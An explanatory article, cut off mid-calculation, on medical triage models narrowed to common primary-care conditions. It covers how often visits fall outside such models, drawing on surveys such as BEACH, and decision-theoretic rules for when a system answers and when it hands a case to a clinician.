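# Medical triage models limited to common primary-care conditions, and how they hand over the cases they do not cover

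## What a triage model does and what it means to narrow one

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Nurses do it in emergency departments and over the telephone. Family doctors do it when they choose between treating a patient and referring them to a specialist. Websites and phone apps have also done part of it for some years. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice moved from battlefields to civilian hospitals, as Naved and Luo (2024) recount in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*.

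Anyone who builds a triage app has to decide how much of medicine to include. A family doctor may meet almost any illness in a year, but a few, such as colds, sore throats and bladder infections, account for a large part of the work. A developer can therefore train a model on those few, get it working well, and have it pass everybody else to a person. For this plan to work, the system also has to recognise the patients it was not built for, and a clinician has to deal with them in time.

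A system's scope is the set of conditions, symptoms and patient groups that its makers built it for and have permission to use it on. Coverage is how much the system takes on, measured as either a number of conditions or a share of visits, and the two measures can differ greatly. K Health, a US company that puts an AI interview in front of a virtual clinic, published data on about 102,000 visits. Eight of the 992 diagnoses made up 69% of the visits, as Kueper (2023) points out in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*. A model for only those eight would cover under 1% of the diagnoses but more than two thirds of the visits. The rest belongs to the long tail, the many conditions that are each rare in primary care but together make up a substantial share of the work. An out-of-scope case is a patient whose true condition or circumstances fall outside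 the scope, whether or not the system detects this.

### From telephone protocols to language models

The earliest diagnostic programs, including Mycin, Internist-1 and QMR, were expert systems for doctors. Specialists wrote down what they knew about diseases and findings, and an inference program used this knowledge to turn a patient's findings into a ranked list of diagnoses, as Kannan, Fries and colleagues (2019) describe in *The accuracy vs. coverage trade-off in patient-facing diagnosis models*. For telephone triage, American nurse lines use the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, rules that direct callers to an ambulance, an emergency room, urgent care or their own doctor. Naved and Luo put their use at 95% of the country's nurse call centres. In England, advisers without clinical training have read out questions from a system named NHS Pathways since 2005, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways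 is a Class 1 medical device*. Symptom checkers then moved such questions online, where patients answer them alone. NHS 111 online, which runs on the Pathways rules, opened in 2017. Some companies replaced the handwritten rules with models that learn from health records. Since late 2022, large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text, have let patients describe their problems in their own words. The NHS plans to put AI triage into its app by April 2028, as Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *NHS Embraces Algorithmic Patient Routing*. In November 2026, the smart-ring maker Oura announced that it would buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary-care company, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *AI is coming for primary care*.

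### One patient with a cough

Joan, an invented patient, is 58 and has been coughing for nine days when she opens her clinic's app. She has an undiagnosed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The app's model covers only common infections and asthma, so her case is out of scope.

The app begins with intake questions about age, sex and main complaint, followed by others that depend on the earlier answers. Intake is usually short. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States that uses K Health's software, patients answer about 25 questions in five minutes, according to Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*. Joan types "cough". She leaves out her sore calf because she sees no connection.

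The app then checks whether the case is in scope. Joan is an adult, she is not pregnant, and cough is on the list of complaints the app accepts, so she passes. An out-of-scope case can also pass because the check compares what the patient reports with the entry rules, and Joan cannot report a clot in the lung.

To estimate urgency, the software then looks for red flags, which are symptoms or facts that call for urgent assessment whatever the likely diagnosis. *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016), which describes the British triage app babylon check, gives a seizure as an example of a single red flag and chest pain with shortness of breath as an example of a combination. The app attaches an outcome such as "hospital" directly to each red flag. For everything else, it adds up points of "clinical worry" across all the answers, and at the end it shows the most urgent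 outcome triggered. NHS Pathways looks for danger signs before the caller chooses a main symptom, but according to NHS England's *How it works*, this opening module rules out only some life-threatening conditions. Joan gets a little breathless on the stairs, puts it down to the cough, and answers "no" to the question about breathlessness, so the estimate comes out low and the software misses her case a second time. Advice that is less urgent than the patient needs is called under-triage, and advice that is more urgent is called over-triage.

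The app then lists bronchitis, a cold and asthma as likely conditions. Its model is closed-set, meaning that it must choose among the conditions it was trained on. An open-set model can also answer "none of these". A system may also abstain, giving no answer because it is too unsure or because the case looks unfamiliar. For example, when the Cedars-Sinai system's estimate of the probability that a patient needs the emergency department falls in a middle range, the software suggests that the physician consider an emergency referral and withholds all its other recommendations. This rule applies when urgency is uncertain, so it would not help Joan, whose answers strongly suggest something mild.

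The app advises Joan to rest, drink fluids and come back if the cough lasts. If she had answered the question about breathlessness differently, the app might have escalated her case, which means deciding to pass it to a human clinician or to emergency care. The handover follows that decision and consists of the transfer of the case, its acceptance by a clinician and the action taken. The handover is the third place where Joan's case can get lost. It may sit in a queue until Tuesday under the heading "probable bronchitis", or the nurse may ring once and get no reply.

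Services differ in whether every patient goes on to see a clinician. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, every patient in the study had a video visit, whatever the software had recommended. In K Health's own service, patients got a list of possible conditions and then chose whether to see a clinician. Over four months, 372,910 people finished the interview and went no further. Kueper asks what happened to them and whether there was any safety protocol for those whose answers had pointed to an urgent condition.

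### Urgency and diagnosis are separate answers

Triage means judging how soon a patient needs care and where, and it can often be done without diagnosing the illness. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care even if the cause is still unknown. The NHS tells users of NHS 111 online that the service does not give a diagnosis. Triage can also be right when the diagnosis is wrong, as when an app mistakenly names bronchitis but correctly tells the patient to see a doctor that night.

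The opposite error, a correct diagnosis with the wrong urgency, is less obvious. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on the case of a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, thirst and mild nausea, whose blood results met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The correct answer was the emergency department. In 5 of 16 runs with the blood results, the tool named ketoacidosis in its explanation but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In all 16 runs with the symptoms alone, it chose the emergency department. The test required a single letter as the answer and did not let the tool ask questions, so a real conversation might have gone differently.

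A plausible diagnosis can lead a model to assign a lower urgency. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models received identical neurological symptoms for men and for women. For young women, the models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull that is more common in that group, and assigned a lower urgency. For men, they named a general pressure problem and advised going to the emergency room. The symptoms needed urgent evaluation with either diagnosis.

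This matters for narrow systems because some products derive urgency from the list of diagnoses. Infermedica, a vendor in Naved and Luo's survey, pairs the most probable causes with a level of care. If a closed-set system with that design doesn't include the patient's condition, it gives the patient a wrong diagnosis and then the urgency that belongs to that diagnosis. Red-flag rules that run separately from the diagnosis partly protect against this, provided that the patient reports the flag.

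### Four ways to narrow a system

The most literal way to narrow a triage model is to give it a fixed list of diagnoses it can output. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports that K Health's model covered 156 common adult conditions at the time, while clinicians in the same visits recorded 992 distinct diagnosis codes. These numbers overstate the gap, because one condition can include several codes (a common ear infection includes four in Kannan and colleagues' grouping). Still, of 71 less common diagnoses that Kueper examined in these data, the software never suggested 12. A closed-set classifier may also make a wrong diagnosis look quite certain, because it typically turns its scores into probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ for the *n* listed conditions, and these must add up to 1. Joan's clot is not on the list,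 so the probability it should have received goes to bronchitis, a cold and asthma.

A developer can instead limit which presenting symptoms the system accepts. NHS 111 online has about 120 topics, handles one symptom at a time and gives no advice about conditions that patients already know they have, according to the NHS's *Help Us Help You* (2022). Limiting the symptoms keeps the number of question paths manageable, but it does much less to limit the range of diseases, since a cough can come from a cold, a clot or a tumour. Researchers also narrow their studies by symptom. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues looked only at respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, for which earlier work had shown high accuracy, and so excluded 290 of the clinic's 1,023 acute visits before making any comparisons.

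The third way to narrow a model is to exclude groups of patients, usually children, pregnant women and people with several chronic illnesses. In *Check your symptoms*, the NHS tells people to phone 111 instead of using the website for a child under 5. In 2016, Babylon check did not yet handle children. Kannan and colleagues trained only on patients aged 18 to 50, to limit the effect of chronic conditions and co-occurring illnesses. These limits are mostly easy to enforce, because most people know their age and whether they have a chronic illness such as diabetes. The exceptions are patients with an undetected pregnancy or chronic illness.

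Narrowing by policy is newer and is used with language models. A general model is trained on text about rare diseases as well as common ones and can respond about any of them, so the developer restricts it with instructions and with rules about who may use it. One example is AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a Boston primary-care clinic. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model without any extra medical training. Prompts led it through five phases: intake, history taking, a check of its provisional diagnoses, a tentative assessment and a wrap-up. The study took adults with a single complaint and excluded known pregnancy and mental health complaints. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care,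 and a physician watched every chat live. Because people checked the scope before the model received anything from the patient, the study gives little information about what the model would do with a patient outside that scope.

### Why developers narrow, and the basic objection

One reason to narrow a triage model is that uncommon diseases provide little training data. Kannan and colleagues drew on nearly two years of outpatient records from Stanford and got 103,989 encounters for 164 diseases, an average of about 630 per disease, but far fewer for the uncommon ones. To balance the set, they capped the common diseases at 3,000 examples each and repeated the examples of the others. They left out very rare diseases. Scarce data is a weaker reason to narrow a general language model, which does not need a separate set of records for each condition.

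A narrow model of any kind is easier to test. Developers commonly test with vignettes, short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer, and a team can write and check vignettes for twenty conditions much more thoroughly than for a thousand. AMIE did not cover mental health complaints because the earlier simulated studies had not validated the system for them. However, vignettes usually represent common conditions, as *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) notes, so a narrow system may score well on a test that contains hardly any of the patients it would miss.

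Approval to operate also favours a narrow claim, because regulators and ethics boards judge a tool for a stated use. NHS Pathways is a registered medical device with published instructions for use, and AMIE's study excluded pregnant patients because of the hospital ethics board's constraints. This pressure is weaker in the United States. Naved and Luo found in 2024 that the Food and Drug Administration had drafted guidance on decision-support tools for patients several times but enforced none of it. Finally, a virtual clinic gains little by recognising a condition that it cannot treat remotely. The American Medical Association's *Telehealth, in-person diagnoses match up nearly 90% of the time* reports that figure from a large Mayo Clinic comparison of video and in-person diagnoses. One purpose of the comparison was to find out which clinical problems a video visit is enough for.

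The basic objection to a narrow model is that patients arrive with symptoms and do not know whether the model covers them. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, contrasts the person at risk of a heart attack, whom such systems can be good at finding, with the woman who says she is "just off", whom they fail. It is hard to see which of 120 topics she should pick. Under the NHS Pathways telephone rules, an adviser who cannot establish a main symptom should ask a clinician. The online version has people with several symptoms choose the one that bothers them most.

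An app can check some limits, such as age, before triage begins, but it can't ask Joan whether her illness is on its list, because she opened the app to find out what she has. It has to infer whether it covers her illness from the same 25 answers, using signs of danger or signs that her case is unlike those in its training data. When doctors manage this, it is because their training in common diseases also teaches them enough about rarer ones to recognise a patient who needs urgent evaluation. A narrow system needs some of that knowledge too, at least enough to recognise that a cough may come from a condition it doesn't cover.

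## Surveys of visits: how few conditions make up most of primary care

How often a patient falls outside a narrow model's coverage depends on how visits are distributed across conditions. The most detailed count comes from BEACH (Bettering the Evaluation and Care of Health), an Australian survey that each year asked about 1,000 randomly chosen general practitioners, or family doctors, to record what they managed in 100 consecutive encounters. *Common general practice presentations and publication frequency* (Glasziou, Britt and colleagues, 2013) used records from 1,941 of these doctors in 2009 and 2010, covering 194,100 encounters and 305,738 problems, where a problem is anything the doctor managed, from high blood pressure to a vaccination. The team ranked the problems by frequency and counted how many it took to reach each share of the work. The last column of the table below divides the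 problems added at each step by the percentage points gained.

| Share of all problems managed | Number of different problems | Problems added per further percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 34 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 102 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 130 | 5.6 |
| 85% | 167 | 7.4 |

Nine problems account for a quarter of primary-care work. Raising a model's coverage from 80% to 85% of that work takes another 37 problems, which together add less than high blood pressure alone, at 5.7%. For each of the 37, a developer would have to find training data, write test cases and settle on safe advice. A longer list can also lower a model's accuracy on the conditions it already covers. No list reaches 100%, since medicine has described more than 11,000 conditions and, by an estimate that Glasziou and colleagues cite, adds about five a week.

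A developer who added conditions in order of frequency and stopped at 85% would include gallbladder disease, ranked 167th, but leave out stroke, ranked 168th.

### Problems and patients

Patients often have more than one problem, about 1.6 per encounter in BEACH, so a model that covers 85% of problems does not cover 85% of patients. Glasziou and colleagues report that 78% of consultations involve only the 167 common problems, 12% combine a common problem with a rarer one, and 10% involve only rarer problems.

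The 12% may be the harder group for a narrow system. If a patient's only problem is not on the system's list, the system has some chance of detecting that nothing fits. If the patient has a urinary infection as well as something rare, the system may match the infection and not check for anything else.

Simple probability explains most of the gap between 85% and 78%. If each problem has the same chance *c* of being on the list, whatever else the patient has, then a patient with *n* problems is fully covered with probability *c*ⁿ. For *c* = 0.85, this is 72% with two problems, 61% with three, and 77% at the BEACH average of 1.6, which is close to the real figure of 78%. By the same formula, the 34 problems that make up half the work would fully cover only about a third of consultations. Coverage is also lower for older or sicker patients, who tend to have more problems. *Work Content of General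 Practitioners in Beijing, China* reports 2.51 problems per encounter, and at that rate a list with 85% of problems would fully cover only about two thirds of visits.

This problem is probably milder for triage apps, because people tend to bring one complaint when they want help quickly. Doctors at an out-of-hours clinic in Munich recorded a single reason for the visit in 82% of 500 patients (Storr, Gahbler and colleagues, 2017, *Reasons for encounters and psychiatric comorbidity in an urban Bavarian primary care*).

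### Visits that need no triage

Much of the BEACH list needs no triage. Immunisation ranks second, general check-ups seventh and prescriptions tenth. With test results and gynaecological check-ups, they make up about 10% of all problems. High blood pressure, diabetes and raised blood lipids account for another 10%. Patients mostly see the doctor about these for a review or a repeat prescription, and high blood pressure and raised lipids usually cause no symptoms that a patient could type into an app.

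The 30 most frequent problems make up 48% of primary-care work. Only about eight of them, which together make up 11% of the work, are complaints that a triage app typically takes: upper respiratory infections, acute bronchitis, sinusitis, gastroenteritis, urinary infections, contact dermatitis, unspecified viral illness and back complaints.

That comparison slightly understates the eight complaints' share, because leaving out routine care also shrinks the total. *Time-motion study in primary health care in moldova* found that new symptoms were the reason for 1,037 of 2,677 visits (39%), and that six visits were emergencies. *Physical examination performed by general practitioners in 5 community health service institutions*, from Beijing, found 685 new symptoms among 1,608 reasons for a visit. If Australian practice is similar, the eight complaints would make up about a quarter of the new-symptom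 work. This estimate is rough because it combines surveys from different countries that count different things, but it is more relevant to a triage developer than the 48% figure. At a virtual clinic such as K Health, a few conditions can make up a much larger share of visits.

### Whether one list fits several countries

The Australian figures are more than fifteen years old, but newer counts from elsewhere show broadly the same pattern. At a general clinic in Shenzhen, the 30 most common health problems made up just over half of the total, according to *Distribution of health problems at the general outpatients' clinic*. The University of Hong Kong's *Prevalence of Diagnosis by ICPC-2 in Primary Care in Hong Kong 2021-22* lists every code that doctors used for 40,984 diagnoses. The ten most common codes account for 49% of these diagnoses, compared with 27% for the top ten in BEACH, and the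 top 40 account for 70%. The other 30% is spread over several hundred codes, more than 70 of which appear only once.

The most common conditions therefore make up a good deal more of Hong Kong's list than of Australia's. Some of the difference comes from how each survey groups its codes, and some from when the surveys were done. For example, COVID vaccination, which did not exist in 2009, made up 5.1% of the Hong Kong diagnoses.

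Poorer countries differ more in which conditions are most common. *Most common reasons for primary care visits in low- and middle-income countries* (Bigio, MacLean and colleagues, 2022) covers 17 usable studies, found by screening 22,279 articles, from seven middle-income countries and no low-income ones. An earlier worldwide review, from 2018, had included only three such countries and mixed them with richer ones. Bigio and colleagues could pool only four studies, from Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa. Patients in these studies most often came with headache, fever, back symptoms, cough and general pain. The most common diagnoses by doctors and nurses at the same clinics were high blood pressure, upper respiratory infection, type 2 diabetes, malaria and routine health maintenance, none of which is on the patients' list.

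Symptoms varied less between the four countries than diagnoses did. Some of the variation is lost in the pooled ranking, because the team gave each study's most common diagnosis 10 points, the next 9, and so on. Malaria came fourth with 10 points out of a possible 40, a score a disease can get by ranking first in one country and missing the top ten in the other three. Bigio and colleagues conclude that each place needs its own list.

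This suggests that a triage model's scope will transfer better between countries if it is defined by symptoms rather than diagnoses. A developer could keep "fever" on the list of covered symptoms in both Lagos and Leeds, but would still need to change the model, because malaria is a serious possibility for a patient with fever in Lagos and rarely is in Leeds.

The recorded share of visits varies most for mental health. *A nationwide analysis of 350 million patient encounters reveals a high volume* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2024) covers Norway's complete primary-care records from 2006 to 2019, with 354.5 million encounters by 4.9 million people. Mental-health conditions accounted for 11.7% of encounters, second only to muscle and joint conditions at 17.4%. Depression and anxiety, the two most common mental-health conditions, made up a little over a third of the mental-health encounters.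 The rest included sleep problems, substance abuse, psychosis and dementia, so a model that handled only depression and anxiety would leave most mental-health encounters to others. In American surveys that the paper cites, a mental-health concern was the main diagnosis in 6.3% of primary-care visits by 2016–2018.

Mash, Fairall and colleagues (2012), in *A Morbidity Survey of South African Primary Care*, found that only 1.3% of 31,451 reasons for a visit were psychological. They thought this was because the clinics, mostly run by nurses, failed to recognise mental illness. A developer who left mental health out of scope, as the AMIE study did, would exclude about a ninth of encounters in Norway. In South Africa the same choice would seem to exclude very few, although patients with mental illness would still come to the clinics.

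The mix of conditions also varies between settings within a country. In the Munich out-of-hours clinic, muscle and joint complaints made up 36% of the reasons for a visit, compared with 19% in ordinary Bavarian practices, and emergency contraception and insect bites were among the four most common specific reasons. In France, *Health Profile of Precarious Migrants* compared general practice with the free clinics that the charity Médecins du Monde runs for migrants in insecure circumstances. Prevention and health maintenance made up 23% of the problems in general practice and 0.2% in the free clinics, while viral hepatitis was five times as common in the free clinics. A list of conditions chosen from French general-practice data would therefore be wrong for a triage model serving these patients.

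### How often a common symptom is serious

How often doctors see a condition is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An average Australian doctor sees high blood pressure every day, and transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke, about seven times a year. Glasziou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often doctors manage a condition and not how much harm it does. Studies that start from a symptom and follow patients to a diagnosis are more useful for triage.

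Cough is mostly harmless. In *Prevalence, aetiologies and prognosis of the symptom cough in primary care*, Bergmann, Haasenritter and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of unselected patients and found that respiratory infections accounted for 73% to 92% of coughs in Western countries. Pneumonia accounted for about 4%, suspected cancer for 0.2% to 1.8%, and heart failure for 0.3%. The median time to recovery was 9 to 11 days. Joan, the invented patient with a blood clot in the lung, tells her app she has been coughing for nine days, which is an ordinary duration. Most of the studies of causes had a high risk of bias in how they reached the diagnosis, which affects the figures for rarer causes most.

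Chest pain is more dangerous, though less so in primary care than hospital data suggest. Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of its causes in *Causes of chest pain in primary care*. In the more reliable studies, a heart attack or acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) caused the pain in 1.5% to 3.6% of patients. Pain from the chest wall was much more common, at 25% to 50%. An earlier review by the same group, which used data mostly from hospitals and emergency departments, found a median of 37% for heart attack and acute coronary syndrome.

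A model trained on emergency-department records would thus start from a risk ten to twenty-five times too high for a family practice. Correcting the starting risk might not be enough, because one study in the review found that the patient's history was not equally informative in groups with high and low rates of heart disease.

The low rates also make overall accuracy a poor measure of safety. A program that ruled out acute coronary syndrome in every patient with chest pain would be right at least 96% of the time.

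*Headache in General Practice* (Frese, Druckrey and Sandholzer, 2014) used a German survey from 1999–2000 in which 231 patients came with headache. Cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, and tumours of the nervous system each accounted for only one patient (0.4%), so the true rates could easily be several times higher or lower. Injuries to the head or neck were the largest dangerous group, at 4.7%, and a patient can usually report an injury.

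The best numbers on how often patients with a common complaint have a serious condition are for back pain. *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses associated with care seeking* (Rhon, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.2 million adults seeking care for a new episode of low back pain in the US military health system. Within 90 days, 2.9% had a diagnosis that red flags are meant to catch, such as cancer, infection, a vertebral fracture or kidney stones. The figure was 1.5% without urinary infections and gynaecological conditions, which not everyone counts as red-flag diagnoses. Cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that needs urgent surgery, affected 187 people, or about 1 in 6,500. The study's patients were young, with a mean age of 35, and the rate of serious conditions may be higher elsewhere. *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags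 for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* gives a range of 1% to 5% for serious spinal disease among primary-care patients with back pain.

For these symptoms, each dangerous cause accounts for at most a few per cent of cases, and often far less than one per cent. A developer who chose conditions by frequency would include colds and back strains but leave out most of the dangerous causes of cough and backache.

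### What a diagnosis code leaves out

All these surveys rely on what a clinician wrote down. Joan's visit would probably be recorded in BEACH as acute bronchitis, which makes up 1.5% of problems, with no mention of her clot. The University of Hong Kong table has one pulmonary embolism among its 40,984 diagnoses and no acute heart attack. Patients with these emergencies often go straight to hospital, which must partly explain the low counts. Missed cases would also lower the counts, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

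In the military data, about four fifths of the red-flag diagnoses came after the first visit, at a median of 22 days for the whole group and 31 days for cancer. A survey of first visits would have counted most of these patients under back pain. Rhon and colleagues warn that a substantial number of the red-flag diagnoses were already in the records before the back pain began, and some others, such as a urinary infection three weeks later, may have had nothing to do with it, so four fifths is not a rate of missed disease. Hospitals can also miss serious disease at first. Melman, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Many people admitted to hospital with a provisional diagnosis*, found that many patients admitted with "nonserious" back pain turned out to have a serious underlying disease.

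Some codes record symptoms rather than diagnoses. Doctors in Hong Kong entered "headache" 191 times, "cough" 125 times and "chest pain" 122 times as the final label, presumably because they did not know the cause or did not yet need to. Other labels depend on what the clinician was looking for. In Munich, psychological conditions made up 1.2% of the recorded reasons for a visit, yet almost 30% of the same patients screened positive for at least one mental disorder on questionnaires. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, but that alone cannot explain so wide a gap. Coding mistakes add to the uncertainty. In the South African survey, the lead researcher recoded a sample of the forms and found that about 11% of the diagnosis codes were wrong.

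Training a model on diagnoses from visit records also trains it on the doctors' errors. If a doctor wrongly records "bronchitis", the patient's answers become an example of bronchitis in the training data. When test records from the same clinic contain the same mistake, the model scores higher for repeating it.

Visit surveys also leave out people who did not see a doctor. Frese and colleagues note that most people never consult a doctor about a headache, but some of them will try an app because it has no waiting room. Serious disease could be rarer among these app users than in the clinic figures, because people who don't see a doctor usually have mild cases. It could also be more common in some groups, such as people who use an app because they have been putting off a visit they need.

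## Decision theory: when a system should answer and when it should hand over

Decision theory offers a way for a triage system to choose, for each patient, between answering and handing over to a clinician. The system would save no work if it handed over every patient with chest pain, and it would miss every heart attack among them if it reassured them all.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. A system should answer when the expected loss from answering is lower than the loss from a clinician's review, and hand the case over when it is higher. The expected loss from answering is the probability of a harmful error multiplied by the loss that error would cause.

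Suppose a review carries a loss of 1 and a missed serious illness a loss of 100. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of serious illness, reassurance has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from a review, so the system should answer. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is 3 and the system should escalate. The two options have the same expected loss at a risk of 1%, so the system should escalate every patient whose risk is above that.

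The average primary-care patient with chest pain has a 1.5% to 3.6% risk of acute coronary syndrome, which is already above the 1% threshold for handover, so the system may reassure only patients whose answers bring their risk below 1%. Cauda equina syndrome affects only about 1 in 6,500 patients with back pain. Sending all of them to a clinician for that reason alone would be justified only if missing one case were at least as bad as carrying out 6,500 unnecessary reviews.

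*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general rule for when a system should abstain. For each answer it could give, the system multiplies the loss from each possible error by the probability of that error and adds the results. It gives the answer with the lowest total, or hands the case over if that total exceeds the loss assigned to a review. A patient with a 0.3% chance of each of five serious illnesses has a total risk of 1.5% and should see a clinician, even though no single illness reaches the threshold for referral.

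The system only needs to determine whether the risk is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with two possible labels, a penalty of 1 for an error and a penalty of 0.2 for a review. The classifier should then answer whenever the probability that its label is correct exceeds 80%, which means the risk of error is below 20%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision. In triage, the risk threshold is much closer to zero. Distinguishing a risk of 0.5% from one of 2% requires data on many patients who turned out to be seriously ill, and developers have few such cases.

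Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) advise against applying the rule directly to probabilities that a model has estimated from data. They prefer to choose the threshold by measuring the model's errors at each setting. The rule also assumes that the clinician always gets the case right, since it includes a penalty for the review but none for a clinician's mistake.

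The penalties assigned to triage decisions matter as much as the probabilities. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three language models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on records from Nigerian primary health centres. Each case called for treatment at the centre, same-day referral or immediate referral. In one scenario, referrals carried a low penalty and keeping an emergency patient at the centre carried a penalty of 50. Referring everybody immediately then gave an average penalty of 0.70 per case, lower than the 0.91 of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another scenario, hospitals were nearly full and unnecessary referrals carried a high penalty. The small model Llama 3.1 8B then had the lowest average penalty, 1.31, although it had downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies to a same-day referral.

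Half of the test cases were emergencies, a far larger share than a clinic sees, which favours referring everybody. Some of the reported costs also look wrong. Under the paper's cost table for its "balanced" scenario, referring everybody immediately works out at 1.2 per case, less than the 1.86 reported for the option ranked best. The exact rankings are therefore doubtful, but the example still shows how a different set of costs can make a dangerous model look like the best choice.

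### Fixing an error rate instead of a price

Many developers would struggle to say how many extra reviews they would accept to avoid one missed blood clot. Franc and colleagues point out that reviews and errors are hard to weigh against each other when they are measured in different units, such as a clinician's minutes and a patient's health. A developer can instead choose an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. Or the developer can fix the share of cases to answer, perhaps because the clinic has a limited number of nurses, and minimise the errors among them.

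Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule. The system answers a case if the expected loss of its best answer is below a cut-off, and hands over the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction or selective classification, the name El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to use labelled cases to choose a cut-off that meets a target error rate with a required level of confidence.

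Evaluators usually judge such a system by plotting the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. A model that gives the right answer for 85 of 100 patients could answer 85% of cases without an error if it ranked every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If it answered 95% of cases, 10 of its 95 answers would be wrong, an error rate of 10.5%, and if it answered every case, the rate would be 15%. If its ranking were no better than chance, the error rate would be about 15% however few cases it answered.

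Real models fall between these two curves. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap from the perfect curve to five causes: cases that nobody could settle from the available information, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, too little test data, and a mix of practical problems that includes a change in the patients. It also reports that recalibration, a remedy developers often use, does little for the ranking. Recalibration rescales a model's probabilities so that, for example, answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. This usually leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so the curve does not change either. Recalibration can still help with Chow's rule, because that rule compares the probability with a fixed threshold.

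The curve also depends on which patients are in the test. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the test data must include examples of the cases the system is meant to reject. If the test has no patients like Joan, who had an undetected lung clot, the curve contains no information about such patients.

### When the clinician can also be wrong

The rule changes if the clinician can also miss a serious illness. Let *m* be the chance that the system's answer misses one, and *h* the chance that the clinician misses it after a review. If a missed illness still counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 100*m* for answering and 1 + 100*h* for handing over. The system should then hand over when *m* − *h* is above 1%, meaning that the clinician's review would lower the chance of a miss by more than one percentage point.

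Suppose that patients who give the same answers as Joan have a 2% chance of a serious illness that the app would miss, and that a nurse's call is worth making only if it lowers this risk by at least 1 percentage point. A nurse who rings and asks the same questions again might lower it to 1.5%, a reduction of 0.5 points, so the call isn't worth making. A clinician who examines Joan's calf and measures her blood oxygen might lower it to 0.4%, a reduction of 1.6 points. The examination would be worth doing even if it took one and a half times the resources of the call. A developer therefore needs to know who will receive the case and what that person can do before setting the threshold for handing over.

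*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach learning to defer and proves that the older rule, with a fixed penalty for review, is the special case in which the expert's expected error is the same for every patient. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer those cases itself despite its low confidence. Likewise, if a doctor's judgement is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer patients from that group. The experiments used partly artificial data because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

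Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the model's most likely answer is. If the model's top diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right and clinicians are right about 80% of such patients, the case goes to a clinician. To teach the model this rule, they add a "defer" output and train it together with the diagnoses.

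Training a model together with its handover rule can especially help a small model. Mozannar and Sontag describe an imaginary population with two groups of patients and an expert who is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on everybody has to fit both groups and may do badly on each. If the handover rule is trained at the same time and sends the larger group to the expert, the model only has to fit the smaller one. A narrow triage model could benefit in the same way, by not using its capacity on patients it will hand over.

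Learning to defer needs examples of clinicians' decisions together with the correct answers, and there are few of either for uncommon conditions. The examples also need to represent the clinician who will take the case, although later work, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), no longer assumes a single fixed expert. Evidence of how well clinicians handle escalated cases has to come from incident reports and handover studies. When forty patients are already waiting for the nurses, one more escalation delays them all, so the threshold for escalating should go up unless the clinic brings in more staff.

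### Low confidence and unfamiliarity

All these rules need a probability that the system's answer is wrong, and a closed-set model can get this badly wrong for a patient with a condition it doesn't cover. Take a model that covers only two kinds of headache, migraine and tension headache, and treats them as equally common. A patient reports a combination of findings that occurs in 1 of 100 migraines and 1 of 1,000 tension headaches. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, the model calculates

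0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.91

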